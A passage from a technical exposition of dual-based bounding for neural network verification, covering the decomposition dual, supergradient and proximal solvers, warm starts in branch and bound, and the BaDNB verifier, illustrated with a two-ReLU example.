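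q(s, t) = −|2s + 3t| − |2s + t| + min(−4s, 0, 4s + 4) + min(−4t, 0, 4t − 4).

This is the same formula the relaxation dual gave once its last λ was fixed at −W_2ᵀ. With a single hidden layer, fixing that λ removes all the redundancy. The difference between the duals grows with depth, because every earlier layer in the relaxation dual has its own free λ.

| Multipliers (s, t) | Input piece | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Bound |
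|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| (−1, ½), from CROWN | −2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| (−½, ½) | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The last row is the optimum because the copies can agree there. At (−½, ½), the minimiser of the input piece is (1, −1), where the weighted sums are x̂_A = (0, 2). In the second piece, the first ReLU has its minimum at (0, 0), so its copy is also 0. For the second ReLU, the corners (−4, 0) and (4, 4) tie at −2, as does every point on the edge between them. One of those points is (2, 3), whose first coordinate matches the 2 from the input piece. With this choice the copies agree, and the resulting point, x = 1, y = −1 with ReLU outputs 0 and 3, is the solution of the LP.

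A solver that checks only corners would miss this agreement. It would pick −4 or 4 for the second ReLU's copy and report a disagreement of −6 or 2, even though the multipliers are optimal. The size of the disagreement is therefore a poor test of whether the solver has finished.

Fixing the second ReLU as active changes its interval to [0, 4] and its term to min(0, 4t − 4). At (−1, 1), the input piece contributes −2 and both ReLU terms are zero, so the bound is −2, the true minimum of f.

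### Why dropping λ never loosens the bound

Theorem 1 of Bunel and colleagues compares the two duals on ReLU networks. For any μ and λ,

q(μ) ≥ d(μ, λ).

De Palma and colleagues added that the two are equal at the best λ, which in the notation above is λ_k = c_k.

The proof compares the two sums term by term. Setting ρ = μ makes the input terms and the constants identical. The only difference is in the contribution of each hidden neuron. In the decomposition dual, this is

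min over x̂ in [l, u] of μx̂ − cσ(x̂).

In the relaxation dual, the neuron contributes two separate minima:

min over x̂ in [l, u] of (μx̂ − λσ(x̂)), plus min over x in [σ(l), σ(u)] of (λ − c)x.

Adding and subtracting λσ(x̂) turns the first expression into the minimum of (μx̂ − λσ(x̂)) + (λ − c)σ(x̂). Minimising the two parts separately cannot give a higher total, because they no longer have to use the same x̂. As x̂ runs over [l, u], σ(x̂) covers exactly [σ(l), σ(u)], so the separate minima are those of the relaxation dual. This proves the inequality for each neuron, and therefore for the sum. If λ = c, the second part vanishes and the two sides are equal.

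The published proof works through the corners of the triangle and covers only ReLUs, but this version holds for any continuous increasing activation.

In the example, the bound at μ_1 = (−½, ½) is −3 in the decomposition dual but −9 in the relaxation dual with λ_1 = (0, 0). The first ReLU accounts for 2 of the difference of 6, because its single minimum is 0 while its separate minima are −2 and 0. The second accounts for the other 4, because its single minimum is −2 while its separate minima are −2 and −4. Those two separate minima occur at x̂ = −4 and x = 4, a combination far outside the triangle. The equality condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For the first ReLU, any λ from −1 to −½ gives the same value. For the second, moving λ away from 1 loosens the bound by four times the distance moved.

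Together, the two parts of the theorem imply that q(μ) is the maximum of d(μ, λ) over λ. De Palma and colleagues describe the decomposition dual as a restriction of the older dual to a space that has half as many dimensions and always contains an optimum. Each point in that space already has the best λ for its μ.

Salman and colleagues had already included the restriction in an appendix. The 2020 work added a derivation from layer subproblems, a comparison with the unrestricted dual, and solvers that work in the smaller space.

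The theorem compares the two functions at the same μ. Two solvers that run for the same time will generally reach different multipliers, so the theorem doesn't determine which will have the better bound. Bunel and colleagues applied the theorem directly on CIFAR-10 images by running supergradient steps on the relaxation dual, discarding the resulting λ and evaluating q at the resulting μ. The new bound was strictly tighter for most of the solutions. Running the steps on q from the beginning gave an even tighter bound in the vast majority of cases. Most of the benefit therefore comes from searching the smaller space rather than from correcting λ at the end.

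### Why the best bound stays the same

The theorem also implies that the two duals have the same maximum. Since q(μ) is at least d(μ, λ) for every pair, the maximum of q is at least that of d. Conversely, d attains every value q(ρ) at λ_k = W_{k+1}ᵀρ_{k+1}, so its maximum is at least that of q. De Palma and colleagues instead apply LP duality to each dual, which also shows that the common maximum is the optimum of the triangle relaxation.

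This is consistent with Guignard and Kim, whose decomposition can give a strictly better optimum than relaxation. They show that the best bound is the optimum over the intersection of the pieces' convex hulls, so decomposition improves the bound only if that intersection is smaller than the relaxation's feasible set. Suppose the piece P_k uses the exact ReLU instead of the triangle. Its inputs x̂_k range over a box, and each ReLU depends on one coordinate, so the convex hull of P_k is one triangle per ambiguous neuron, followed by the linear layer. Intersecting the hulls of all the pieces gives the triangle relaxation again.

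The relaxation dual already reaches these triangles, even though it moves the exact equation x = relu(x̂) into the objective with a multiplier. In the whole-number example, moving an inequality into the objective lost the restriction to whole numbers, and the second copy restored it. In a neural network cut layer by layer, there is no comparable restriction to restore.

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, its bounds are "provably at least as tight" as those of earlier dual algorithms. This comparison is between bounds at given multipliers, because both solvers would return the same bound if run to convergence. A decomposition can improve the optimum only if its subproblems capture how neurons interact, as the larger subproblems in later work do, but these are harder to solve.

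### Starting from a bound-propagation result

The decomposition dual can also start from any bound that a backward pass has computed. Bunel and colleagues proved this for the method of Wong and Kolter, and De Palma and colleagues extended it to bound propagation in general, including CROWN. The pass produces vectors μ_k and λ_k for every layer. If we set ρ_k = μ_k and discard λ_k, q(ρ) equals the propagated bound.

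The equality follows from checking each kind of neuron. The backward pass satisfies λ_k = W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1}, so c = λ. A passing ReLU has μ = λ, and a blocking one has μ = 0, so in both cases the coefficient of x̂ is zero and the neuron contributes nothing. For an ambiguous ReLU there are two cases:

- If λ is negative, μ = αλ for some slope α between 0 and 1. The candidates αλl and (α − 1)λu are both at least zero, so the minimum is 0.
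- If λ is positive, μ = λu/(u − l). The candidates μl and (μ − λ)u both equal λul/(u − l), which is negative. This is −λ times the intercept of the triangle's upper edge, exactly the term that appears in the propagated bound.

In their proof, De Palma and colleagues state that the candidate (μ − λ)u is never negative, but that holds only when λ is zero or negative. For positive λ it equals the other negative candidate, so the error doesn't affect the minimum or the conclusion.

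The initialisation requires only the backward pass, and a solver that keeps the best value found can never end with a worse bound than it started with. However, the starting point lies on a kink of q. For every ambiguous ReLU with positive λ, two corners tie, and the solver's choice between them determines the direction of its first step.

In the example, a step from CROWN's point, (s, t) = (−1, ½), can improve or worsen the bound, depending on how the solver breaks ties. The input piece has its minimum at (−1, −1), so x̂_A = (−4, −4). The corners (0, 0) and (4, 4) tie for the first ReLU, and (−4, 0) and (4, 4) tie for the second. If the solver takes the first corner in each pair, x̂_B = (0, −4) and the disagreement is (4, 0). A step of size 1/8 then raises s to −½, leaves t at ½ and improves the bound from −4 to the optimal −3. If the solver takes (4, 4) for both, the disagreement is (8,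 8), and a step of the same size leads to (0, 1.5), where the bound is −12.

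## 2020: the supergradient and proximal solvers

Bunel and colleagues proposed two solvers for the decomposition dual that differ in how they handle ties among minimizers of the inner problem, such as those at CROWN's multipliers. The supergradient solver moves the multipliers along the disagreement between the two copies of each layer, in steps short enough to limit the harm from choosing a bad minimizer. The proximal solver first shrinks the disagreement by approximately solving a smooth problem, then moves the multipliers in proportion to the disagreement that remains.

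### The supergradient solver

1. Run one backward pass of bound propagation and set every ρ_k to the μ_k it produces.
2. Go backwards through the network and compute c_k = W_{k+1}ᵀρ_{k+1} for each hidden layer and g = W_1ᵀρ_1 for the input.
3. Minimise each layer subproblem. The minimisers are x_0, x̂_{B,k} and x_k.
4. Add up the minima and the constants from the biases. The sum is q(ρ), a valid bound. Store it if it beats the best one so far.
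5. Go forwards through the network and compute x̂_{A,1} = W_1x_0 + b_1 and x̂_{A,k+1} = W_{k+1}x_k + b_{k+1}.
6. Move each ρ_k along x̂_{B,k} − x̂_{A,k}, using a step size that shrinks as the run goes on.
7. Go back to step 2 until the iterations run out. Then evaluate q at the last multipliers and return the best bound.

Bunel and colleagues started from the multipliers of Wong and Kolter's method. De Palma and colleagues switched to CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds on ReLU networks. The pseudocode in both papers returns q at the final multipliers, which can be worse than the starting bound. Keeping the best bound found takes one comparison per iteration, since step 4 already computes q(ρ).

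### Why a step can lower the bound

At CROWN's point in the two-ReLU example, (s, t) = (−1, ½), the bound is −4 and two corners tie for each ReLU, so there are four possible supergradients at the corners. A step of size 1/8 has a very different effect with each:

| Corner, first ReLU | Corner, second ReLU | Supergradient | New multipliers | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | (−½, ½) | −3 |
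| (4, 4) | (−4, 0) | (8, 0) | (0, ½) | −4 |
| (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 8) | (−½, 3/2) | −10 |
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (8, 8) | (0, 3/2) | −12 |

A small step along (4, 8) does improve the bound, which reaches −3.75 at a step size of 1/64. At that point the coefficient of x in the input piece, 2s + 3t, passes through zero, and the minimiser jumps from x = −1 to x = 1. Beyond this kink the bound falls three times as fast as it rose. It is back to its starting value at a step size of 1/48, and at 1/8 it is −10.

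A supergradient g at ρ gives only an upper limit on q elsewhere:

q(ρ′) ≤ q(ρ) + gᵀ(ρ′ − ρ) for every ρ′.

Any better multipliers therefore lie on the side towards which g points, so a short enough step brings the multipliers closer to the best ones, even if the bound gets worse for a while. If q* is the best value, every step size below 2(q* − q(ρ))/‖g‖² is short enough. For the supergradient (4, 8), this limit is 2 · 1/80 = 1/40. Because q* is unknown in practice, solvers use a schedule of decreasing step sizes, and the bound will sometimes fall.

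Both papers use Adam, a standard update rule for training neural networks, instead of the plain step. Adam keeps a running average of each entry of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This largely removes the scale of the gradient, so in the first iteration every multiplier with a nonzero supergradient entry moves by almost exactly the step size, whether the entry is 4 or 8. With a step size of 0.01, all four choices in the table raise the bound from −4 to −3.96. The bad ties do no harm here, but progress is slow because the first multiplier has to move by 0.25 to reach an optimal value, which takes about 25 steps.

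Adam still requires choosing a step-size schedule. For the relaxation dual, De Palma and colleagues tried a constant step size and one that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the iteration number, but both did worse than a linear decrease between two values.

### From a penalty on ρ to a smooth problem

A proximal method maximises the dual together with a penalty for moving far from the current multipliers ρᵗ:

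ρᵗ⁺¹ = the ρ that maximises q(ρ) − Σ_k (η_k/2)‖ρ_k − ρ_kᵗ‖².

The user chooses the positive weight η_k. If the solver finds this maximum exactly, the bound cannot get worse, because staying at ρᵗ has no penalty and gives the value q(ρᵗ). The supergradient solver does not have this guarantee.

The function q is itself a minimum, so finding ρᵗ⁺¹ is a maximisation over ρ of a minimum over the network variables. The two operations can trade places because the pieces P_k are convex and bounded, and the penalised objective is linear in the network variables and concave in ρ. Write r_k = x̂_{B,k} − x̂_{A,k} for the disagreement at layer k. For fixed network variables, the part that depends on ρ_k is

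ρ_kᵀr_k − (η_k/2)‖ρ_k − ρ_kᵗ‖².

Its derivative is zero at

ρ_k = ρ_kᵗ + r_k/η_k.

Substituting this value back gives (ρ_kᵗ)ᵀr_k + ‖r_k‖²/η_k − ‖r_k‖²/(2η_k). The last two terms combine, and what remains is a minimisation over the network variables alone:

L = x̂_{A,n} + Σ_k (ρ_kᵗ)ᵀr_k + Σ_k ‖r_k‖²/(2η_k).

This function, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a quadratic penalty for disagreement to the expression inside q. The solver alternates between minimising L over the pieces P_0, …, P_{n−1} and updating the multipliers with the formula for ρ_k above. Optimisation textbooks call this the method of multipliers.

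The value of q was the same whether a piece contained the exact ReLU or its triangle. But L is quadratic, so its minimum may lie on an edge or in the interior of the triangle. The convex hulls are therefore needed here, both to swap the two operations and to get the right minimum.

### What η trades off

A small η lets the multipliers move far in one update. In the example, q rises by 4 for each unit that s increases from −1, until s reaches −¾, where the bound is −3. With any η up to 16, the exact proximal step from (−1, ½) reaches (−¾, ½). With η = 100, the step moves s by only 4/100 and gives a bound of −3.84.

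A large η makes the inner problem easier. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to stronger convexity, but that describes the penalty on ρ, whose weight is η/2. The quadratic term in L has weight 1/(2η), so L gets flatter as η grows. The inner solver, a Frank–Wolfe algorithm, benefits because it repeatedly replaces L with a linear approximation, which is more accurate when L is flatter. The standard error bound for Frank–Wolfe is proportional to the curvature, and so to 1/η.

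When η is very large, the quadratic term almost disappears and the method approaches a supergradient method with step size 1/η. Increasing η therefore makes the inner problems easier but the multiplier updates smaller. Starting with a small η and increasing it during the run gives large updates first and smaller ones later.

### The Frank–Wolfe step

The minimum of L has no simple formula because the quadratic term couples each layer to the next. Frank and Wolfe's algorithm, published in 1956 for quadratic programs, reduces the problem to a series of linear minimisations. At each step, it linearises the objective at the current point, finds the feasible point that minimises this approximation, and moves part of the way towards that point.

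A Frank–Wolfe step needs no projection, because the new point lies on the segment between two feasible points and P_k is convex. An ordinary gradient step can leave P_k, and the solver would then have to find the nearest point in the set. This projection is a quadratic program, because the constraints defining P_k include a whole linear layer as well as the triangles.

The linear minimisation is one the supergradient solver already performs. Write

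ρ′_k = ρ_k + r_k/η_k

for the multipliers that the next update would produce if it happened now. The gradient of L with respect to x̂_{B,k} is ρ′_k, and the gradient with respect to x̂_{A,k} is −ρ′_k. (For x̂_{A,k+1} both papers print −ρ_k with a superscript t+1, but the index should be k+1.) The linear approximation of L is thus, up to a constant,

x̂_{A,n} + Σ_k ρ′_kᵀ(x̂_{B,k} − x̂_{A,k}),

which is the expression that q(ρ′) minimises. Finding a Frank–Wolfe direction at the current copies is the same work as finding a supergradient of q at ρ′, with the same corners and the same signs. Bach treated the general case in *Duality between Subgradient and Conditional Gradient Methods* (2015), where "conditional gradient" is another name for the Frank–Wolfe direction.

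The supergradient solver uses the minimiser to measure the disagreement and then discards it, while the proximal solver averages it into the current copies. Averaging lets the copies settle on the edge of a triangle, as the second ReLU's copy must at the optimum of the example. If the proximal method's inner solutions are accurate, the disagreement goes to zero as the multipliers converge, so it can be used to test whether the solver has finished.

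### One layer at a time

L is smooth and each block of variables has its own feasible set, so the Frank–Wolfe algorithm can update one block at a time and use the result immediately in the next update. To speed up convergence, Bunel and colleagues chose these block-coordinate steps instead of moving all copies at once. The block for P_k consists of x̂_{B,k} and x̂_{A,k+1}, the input and output of one layer subproblem.

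Let ẑ_{B,k} and ẑ_{A,k+1} be the minimisers of the subproblem at the prices ρ′_k and ρ′_{k+1}. The new copies are

γ times the minimisers plus (1 − γ) times the old copies,

for some γ from 0 to 1. Along this segment, L is a quadratic function of γ, so the best step size has a formula:

γ_k = [ρ′_kᵀ(x̂_{B,k} − ẑ_{B,k}) − ρ′_{k+1}ᵀ(x̂_{A,k+1} − ẑ_{A,k+1})] / [‖x̂_{B,k} − ẑ_{B,k}‖²/η_k + ‖x̂_{A,k+1} − ẑ_{A,k+1}‖²/η_{k+1}].

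The solver clips the result to the interval [0, 1]. For the input piece, the terms with x̂_B drop out. For the last piece, ρ′_n = −1 and the second term of the denominator is zero, because the network's output has no multiplier. The numerator is the amount by which the target improves the linear approximation, so it is never negative and, apart from rounding errors, only the upper limit of 1 can take effect.

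The supergradient solver has no equivalent formula because a supergradient doesn't give the distance to the next kink. The proximal solver still has one parameter to set, the weight η.

The complete algorithm is as follows.

1. Run one backward pass to get starting multipliers, and set x̂_A and x̂_B to the minimisers of the layer subproblems there.
2. For k = 0, …, n−1 in turn, compute ρ′_k and ρ′_{k+1} from the current copies, solve P_k at these prices, compute γ_k, and move x̂_{B,k} and x̂_{A,k+1} towards the solution.
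3. Repeat step 2 for a fixed number of passes. Both papers use two.
4. Add r_k/η_k to each ρ_k.
5. Go back to step 2 until the iterations run out, then evaluate q(ρ) and return it.

The last evaluation is necessary because the block steps don't produce a valid bound. By the time the solver reaches P_{k+1}, the copy x̂_{A,k+1} has changed, so ρ′_{k+1} differs from the multiplier that P_k used. The sum of minima computed with mismatched multipliers is not a value of q.

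### The steps on the example

If the solver starts again at ρ = (−1, ½) with η = 8 and breaks the ties in favour of x̂_B = (0, −4), the disagreement is r = (4, 0), because the input piece gives x̂_A = (−4, −4). The update then gives ρ′ = (−½, ½).

With these multipliers, the input piece has its minimum at the corner (1, −1) of the square, where the weighted sums are (0, 2). These sums are the target for x̂_A. The step size is γ = 1/((4² + 6²)/8) = 1/6.5 = 2/13, or about 0.15. The step moves x̂_A to (−3.38, −3.08) and ρ′ to (−0.58, 0.38).

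The solver updates the activation piece next. The first ReLU's copy stays at (0, 0), which is still the best corner. For the second ReLU, (4, 4) is now better than the current corner (−4, 0). A step of size 3/26 moves its copy up the top edge of the triangle from x̂ = −4 to x̂ = −3.08, the second entry of x̂_A. The remaining disagreement is r = (3.38, 0).

If the solver updated the multipliers now, it would reach (−0.58, ½). A second pass reduces the disagreement to (2.96, 0), and the update then gives (−0.63, ½). Solving the inner problem exactly would leave a disagreement of (2, 0) and give (−¾, ½). All three points have the best possible bound, −3, because every s from −¾ to −¼ is optimal when t = ½.

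The supergradient solver also gets to −3 in one step from this choice of corners. The two methods differ when ties break badly. Suppose the solver starts with x̂_B = (0, 4) instead. The disagreement is (4, 8), and a supergradient step of size 1/8 takes the bound down to −10. The proximal solver with η = 8 proceeds differently:

| Step | x̂_A | x̂_B | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−4, −4) | (0, 4) | (4, 8) |
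| Pass 1, input piece, γ = ½ | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Pass 1, activation piece, γ = ½ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Pass 2, input piece, γ = ½ | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Pass 2, activation piece, γ = ½ | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) | (2, 0) |

The first ReLU has a tie in pass 1, and the table assumes that it stays at (0, 0). After two passes the disagreement is exactly (2, 0), so the update gives (−¾, ½) and a bound of −3. If the solver had stopped after one pass, the disagreement would have been zero and the multipliers would not have changed. A zero disagreement indicates convergence only if the inner problem is solved accurately.

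The order of the steps also matters. The 2020 pseudocode updates the multipliers before the first inner pass, so its first update is a plain supergradient step of size 1/η. From x̂_B = (0, 4), this step gives the bound of −10. The last inner passes also compute copies that no later update uses. The 2021 pseudocode runs the inner passes before updating the multipliers.

Two inner passes rarely solve the inner problem exactly on a real network, so the guarantee that the bound never gets worse does not apply to the solver tested in the papers.

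### Momentum

Adam's running average of past gradients gives the supergradient solver momentum, which smooths out steps that would otherwise zigzag. Bunel and colleagues added a similar term to the proximal update. With a coefficient β between 0 and 1, it becomes

π_k ← βπ_k + r_k/η_k,

ρ_k ← ρ_k + π_k.

If the disagreement stays the same for many iterations, the steps grow to 1/(1 − β) times their original length, or 1.43 times for β = 0.3.

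Momentum does not change the inner problem. Replacing ρ_kᵗ + r_k/η_k with the momentum update in the penalised dual adds only the term −(η_k/2)‖βπ_k‖², because the products of π_k and r_k cancel. This term doesn't depend on the network variables, so the gradient of L, the Frank–Wolfe targets and the step sizes are unchanged. However, the update no longer exactly maximises the penalised dual, even when the inner problem is solved exactly. De Palma and colleagues justify momentum by analogy with Adam and with earlier work on accelerating proximal methods, and give no proof for this problem.

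### Both solvers on a GPU

Both solvers consist of forward and backward passes through the network, apart from entry-by-entry work such as comparing corners. Bunel and colleagues built them from layers that PyTorch, a deep learning library, already provides. The published code from OVAL, the Oxford research group behind both papers, uses PyTorch for tensor operations and requires Gurobi for the LPs and integer programs.

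The solvers apply convolutional filters directly. For the backward direction, libraries have a transposed convolution that uses the same weights.

The solvers also handle many minimisations at once, just as training handles many images at once. Every array gets an extra dimension that runs over the problems in the batch, while all problems share the network's weights. Three kinds of problem can go into a batch:

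- Bounds for different neurons of one layer. They have the same earlier layers and the same intermediate bounds, and only the objective differs.
- The lower and upper limits of the same neuron, which are two minimisations with opposite signs.
- Different nodes of a branch-and-bound tree. The objective is the same, but each node has its own l_k and u_k.

Within branch and bound, De Palma and colleagues took the B open nodes with the lowest bounds, split each in two, and bounded all 2B children together, with B between 100 and 1,600 depending on the experiment. When they also recomputed intermediate bounds for every child, a batch covered children and neurons and contained up to 45,000 bounds. They computed these large batches with bound propagation rather than the iterative solvers.

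A solver can't batch layers of the same network in this way, because it needs the intermediate bounds of all earlier layers before it can bound layer k. The proximal solver's block steps must also run in order, because each piece uses the copies that the previous piece has just updated. The supergradient solver's subproblems are independent, so they can run in parallel.

### Time and memory per iteration

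A supergradient iteration takes one backward and one forward pass. A proximal iteration with two inner passes takes two of each and also computes the step sizes. De Palma and colleagues measured the time per iteration indirectly, by tuning the number of iterations until every solver took about the same average time. In their branch-and-bound experiments, as in those of Bunel and colleagues, 100 proximal iterations took about as long as 160 supergradient iterations on the decomposition dual and 260 on the relaxation dual.

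An iteration on the decomposition dual therefore takes about 1.6 times as long as one on the older dual, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the decomposition dual's more complicated feasible set. To make up for taking fewer steps in the same time, its smaller search space has to let each step improve the bound more. It apparently did, because in the branch-and-bound experiments of both papers the search was faster on average with either new solver than with the older dual.

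Counting the arrays each solver stores gives an estimate of its memory use. For each hidden neuron and each bound, the relaxation dual needs eight numbers: two multipliers, four running averages for Adam and two violations. The supergradient solver on the decomposition dual needs four: one multiplier, two running averages and one disagreement. The proximal solver also needs four (the multiplier, the two copies and the momentum term), or three without momentum. Both also use temporary space for the current layer, and each node adds its own l and u.

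For output bounds these amounts are small. The "Wide" network in the experiments of De Palma and colleagues has 6,244 ReLUs, so 200 nodes need about five million numbers, or 20 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format. Tight intermediate bounds need far more memory. The second hidden layer of that network has 2,048 neurons and therefore 4,096 bounds to compute, and each of those problems has 4,096 multipliers for the first hidden layer. At four numbers per multiplier, this is about 270 megabytes for a single node and 54 gigabytes for 200 nodes. Using smaller batches would solve the memory problem but take longer. De Palma and colleagues ruled out iterative solvers for intermediate bounds within the tree because they would take too long, and used bound propagation instead.

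### Published settings

The two papers use the same settings for the solvers, apart from the starting point for single bounds:

| Setting | Bounds on one network output | Nodes in branch and bound |
|---|---|---|
| Supergradient step size, with Adam | from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁴, linearly | from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁴, linearly |
| Proximal weight η, same for all layers | from 10 up to 500, linearly | 100 throughout |
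| Momentum coefficient | 0.3 | none |
| Inner passes per proximal iteration | 2 | 2 |
| Starting multipliers | Wong and Kolter (2020), CROWN (2021) | the parent node's |

The relaxation dual used the same step sizes as the supergradient solver. De Palma and colleagues report that these were the best values for both, which makes the comparison fairer. They tuned the settings for single bounds on a small subset of the CIFAR-10 test images, and didn't claim that the values carry over to other networks. They probably won't always, because doubling every weight in the last layer doubles the best multipliers but doesn't change the length of Adam's steps.

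The step sizes also limit how far the multipliers can move. With Adam, a multiplier moves by roughly the step size at each iteration when its supergradient keeps the same sign, and by less when the sign changes. A schedule that falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ over 160 iterations lets it move about 0.09 in total. De Palma and colleagues chose the smaller initial step for branch and bound because each node starts from its parent's multipliers. From a poor starting point, the same schedule would end before the solver got near the optimum. In the two-ReLU example, CROWN's point is 0.25 from the nearest optimal multipliers, almost three times as far as the schedule allows.

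## 2020 to 2021: reusing multipliers inside branch and bound

Branch and bound solves thousands of nearly identical minimisation problems. A child node differs from its parent in the state of one ReLU, and perhaps in the intermediate bounds of later layers. Bunel and colleagues therefore warm-start the solver on each child from its parent's final multipliers. Only the root node starts from bound propagation.

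### Why the parent's multipliers carry over

Let q be the decomposition dual of the parent and q′ that of the child. Suppose the child's intermediate bounds are no looser than the parent's, so that l′_k ≥ l_k and u′_k ≤ u_k for every neuron. Then

q′(ρ) ≥ q(ρ) for every ρ.

Both functions minimise the same expression, x̂_{A,n} + Σ_k ρ_kᵀ(x̂_{B,k} − x̂_{A,k}), so the child's minimum cannot be lower if its feasible set is contained in the parent's. The input piece P_0 is the same in both nodes. In every other piece, each neuron's pair (x̂, x) ranges over the convex hull of the ReLU's graph on that neuron's interval. Shortening the interval keeps only part of the graph, so the new hull lies inside the old one. Splitting a ReLU also shortens its interval, to [0, u] if it is fixed as active and to [l, 0] if it is fixed as inactive. The linear layer that follows doesn't change, so each piece of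 the child lies inside the matching piece of the parent.

So the child starts with a bound at least as good as the parent's. The inequality holds at every ρ, so the parent's run need not have converged. It doesn't depend on the decomposition either, because the boxes in the relaxation dual shrink in the same way. Bunel and colleagues gave that dual the same warm start in their experiments. Integer-programming solvers can also reuse dual information. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the dual bounds from one search tree as a valid starting bound for a related problem.

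The guarantee covers only the starting point, since later steps can lower the bound. If they do, a verifier can instead use the parent's bound, which is valid for the child because the child's inputs are a subset of the parent's.

The condition on the intermediate bounds can fail if a verifier recomputes them after a split. CROWN's lower slope jumps from 1 to 0 when u drops below −l, so a tighter interval in one layer can loosen a bound in the next. For example, the lower bound on relu(x) − 0.9x is −0.1 on [−1, 1], where the slope is 1, but −0.81 on the shorter interval [−1, 0.9], where the slope is 0. Keeping the tighter of the old and new bounds for each neuron avoids the problem.

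### The example after one split

At the root of the two-ReLU example, the best multipliers are (s, t) = (−½, ½) and the bound is −3. Splitting on the second ReLU changes only that neuron's term, from min(−4t, 0, 4t − 4) to min(0, 4t − 4) in the active child and min(−4t, 0) in the inactive child. All three expressions equal −2 at t = ½, so both children start at −3 when they reuse the root's multipliers.

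In the active child, the input piece still gives x̂_A = (0, 2), and the activation piece gives x̂_B = (0, 4). The disagreement is (0, 2), and a step of size ¼ raises t to 1. The bound is now −2.

The inactive child needs two steps. The disagreement is first (0, −6), and a step of size 1/12 lowers t to 0, which gives a bound of −2. The input piece then has its minimum at (−1, −1), where both weighted sums are −4. The first ReLU's copy is 0, and every value of the second ReLU's copy gives the same minimum, so we can choose −4. The disagreement is now (4, 0), and a step of size ⅛ along it brings s to 0 and raises the bound to 0.

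Both results are exact, because f has a minimum of −2 where 3x + y ≥ 0 and of 0 where 3x + y ≤ 0. The LP could not prove at the root that f + 2.5 is positive. The lower bounds on f + 2.5 are now 0.5 and 2.5 in the two children, so three nodes are enough to prove it.

| Multipliers | Second ReLU active | Second ReLU inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's, (−½, ½) | −3 | −3 |
| New backward pass, CROWN's slope of 1 | −2 | −4 |
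| New backward pass, slope of ½ | −2 | −2 |
| Best | −2 | 0 |

In a network this small, a new backward pass can give a tighter bound than the parent's multipliers, because only the new pass accounts for the split. It can also give a looser bound, as CROWN does in the inactive child. A solver could evaluate q at both points and start from the better one, which would take one extra pass per node. The solvers in the two papers always start from the parent's multipliers.

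### Shorter steps

With a warm start, Adam begins at a step size of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻². The copies of many neurons disagree even at optimal multipliers, so a first step of 10⁻² could displace thousands of nearly optimal multipliers, and the solver would need part of its short run to move them back.

The drawback is that a multiplier can move by at most about 0.09 in one run, while t in the active child above has to move by 0.5. Warm starts partly make up for this, since each child starts from its parent's final multipliers. At a node ten splits below the root, the multipliers have been updated over eleven runs of 160 iterations, though each run had a slightly different objective.

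Storing the multipliers takes little memory, about 25 kilobytes per node for the "Wide" network, and two sibling nodes can share their parent's copy.

### Children with no feasible point

Some splits leave a node that no input can reach. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and two ReLUs have inputs x − ½ and −x − ½. Each can be active, but not both, since that would need x ≥ ½ and x ≤ −½. An LP solver reports such a node as infeasible. A dual solver has no such report, and its bound grows without limit instead. With multipliers s and t on the two neurons, the input piece contributes

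(s + t)/2 − |s − t|.

If s and t both equal M, this is M, and the two ReLU terms are zero once M is large enough. The bound therefore grows without limit as M increases, and the verifier discards the node as soon as the bound is positive. This is correct because a node without inputs cannot contain a counterexample. With short steps, however, M grows by at most 0.09 per run, so a verifier may split an impossible node several times before discarding it.

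De Palma and colleagues tried to detect empty nodes earlier by also computing an upper bound on the maximum of the output over each node. If the lower bound on the minimum rises above the upper bound on the maximum, the node is empty. On three benchmark networks, the check cut the average number of nodes by 12 to 16% but increased running time by 2 to 13%.

### BaDNB

BaBSR, a verifier from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), solves an LP with Gurobi at every node. In their 2020 experiments, Bunel and colleagues replaced only that component with the new solvers. De Palma and colleagues then redesigned the rest of the search around fast dual bounds and called the result BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound). BaDNB works on batches of the open nodes with the lowest bounds and differs from BaBSR in four main ways.

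BaBSR recomputes intermediate bounds after every split. In the smallest benchmark network, the second and third hidden layers have 1,024 and 100 neurons, so a split in the first layer requires 2,248 new lower and upper bounds. BaDNB computes intermediate bounds only once, at the root, and takes the better of the CROWN and Wong and Kolter bounds for each layer. After that, only the intervals of the split neurons change. The triangle relaxations deeper in the tree are looser than they would be with recomputation, but nodes are much faster to process, and the condition for the warm start holds automatically.

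**Number of iterations.** Extra iterations improve the bound less and less, and so do extra splits as the tree gets deeper. BaDNB starts with a small number of proximal iterations and moves to a larger one when splitting pays less than tighter bounding would. To estimate what splitting pays, it keeps a running average of the improvement from parent to child:

i(p) = θ·(bound of p − bound of its parent) + (1 − θ)·i(parent),

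where θ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. To estimate what more iterations would pay, it bounds one test node, the first it meets at depth 4, with each setting. It switches to the next setting when, for the node with the lowest bound in the batch,

i(p) < (gain on the test node) × (time at the current setting)/(time at the next).

If the next setting takes twice as long and tightens the test node's bound by 0.10, the solver switches to it once recent splits tighten the bound by less than 0.05.

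BaBSR looks for a counterexample, an input that disproves the property, by evaluating the network at the input from the LP's solution. BaDNB doesn't solve the LP to optimality, so it uses the last x_0 from the inner minimisation. This point may violate the node's splits, but it is still an allowed input, so a negative output there is a real counterexample. In the example, the minimiser at (−½, ½) is (1, −1), where f reaches its true minimum. The group's released verifier, *oval bab*, uses an adversarial attack instead.

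To choose which ReLU to split, filtered smart branching scores all ReLUs with one backward pass and shortlists at most two per layer. It then bounds both children of each shortlisted ReLU with CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, and splits the ReLU whose worse child has the highest bound.

### The 2020 measurements

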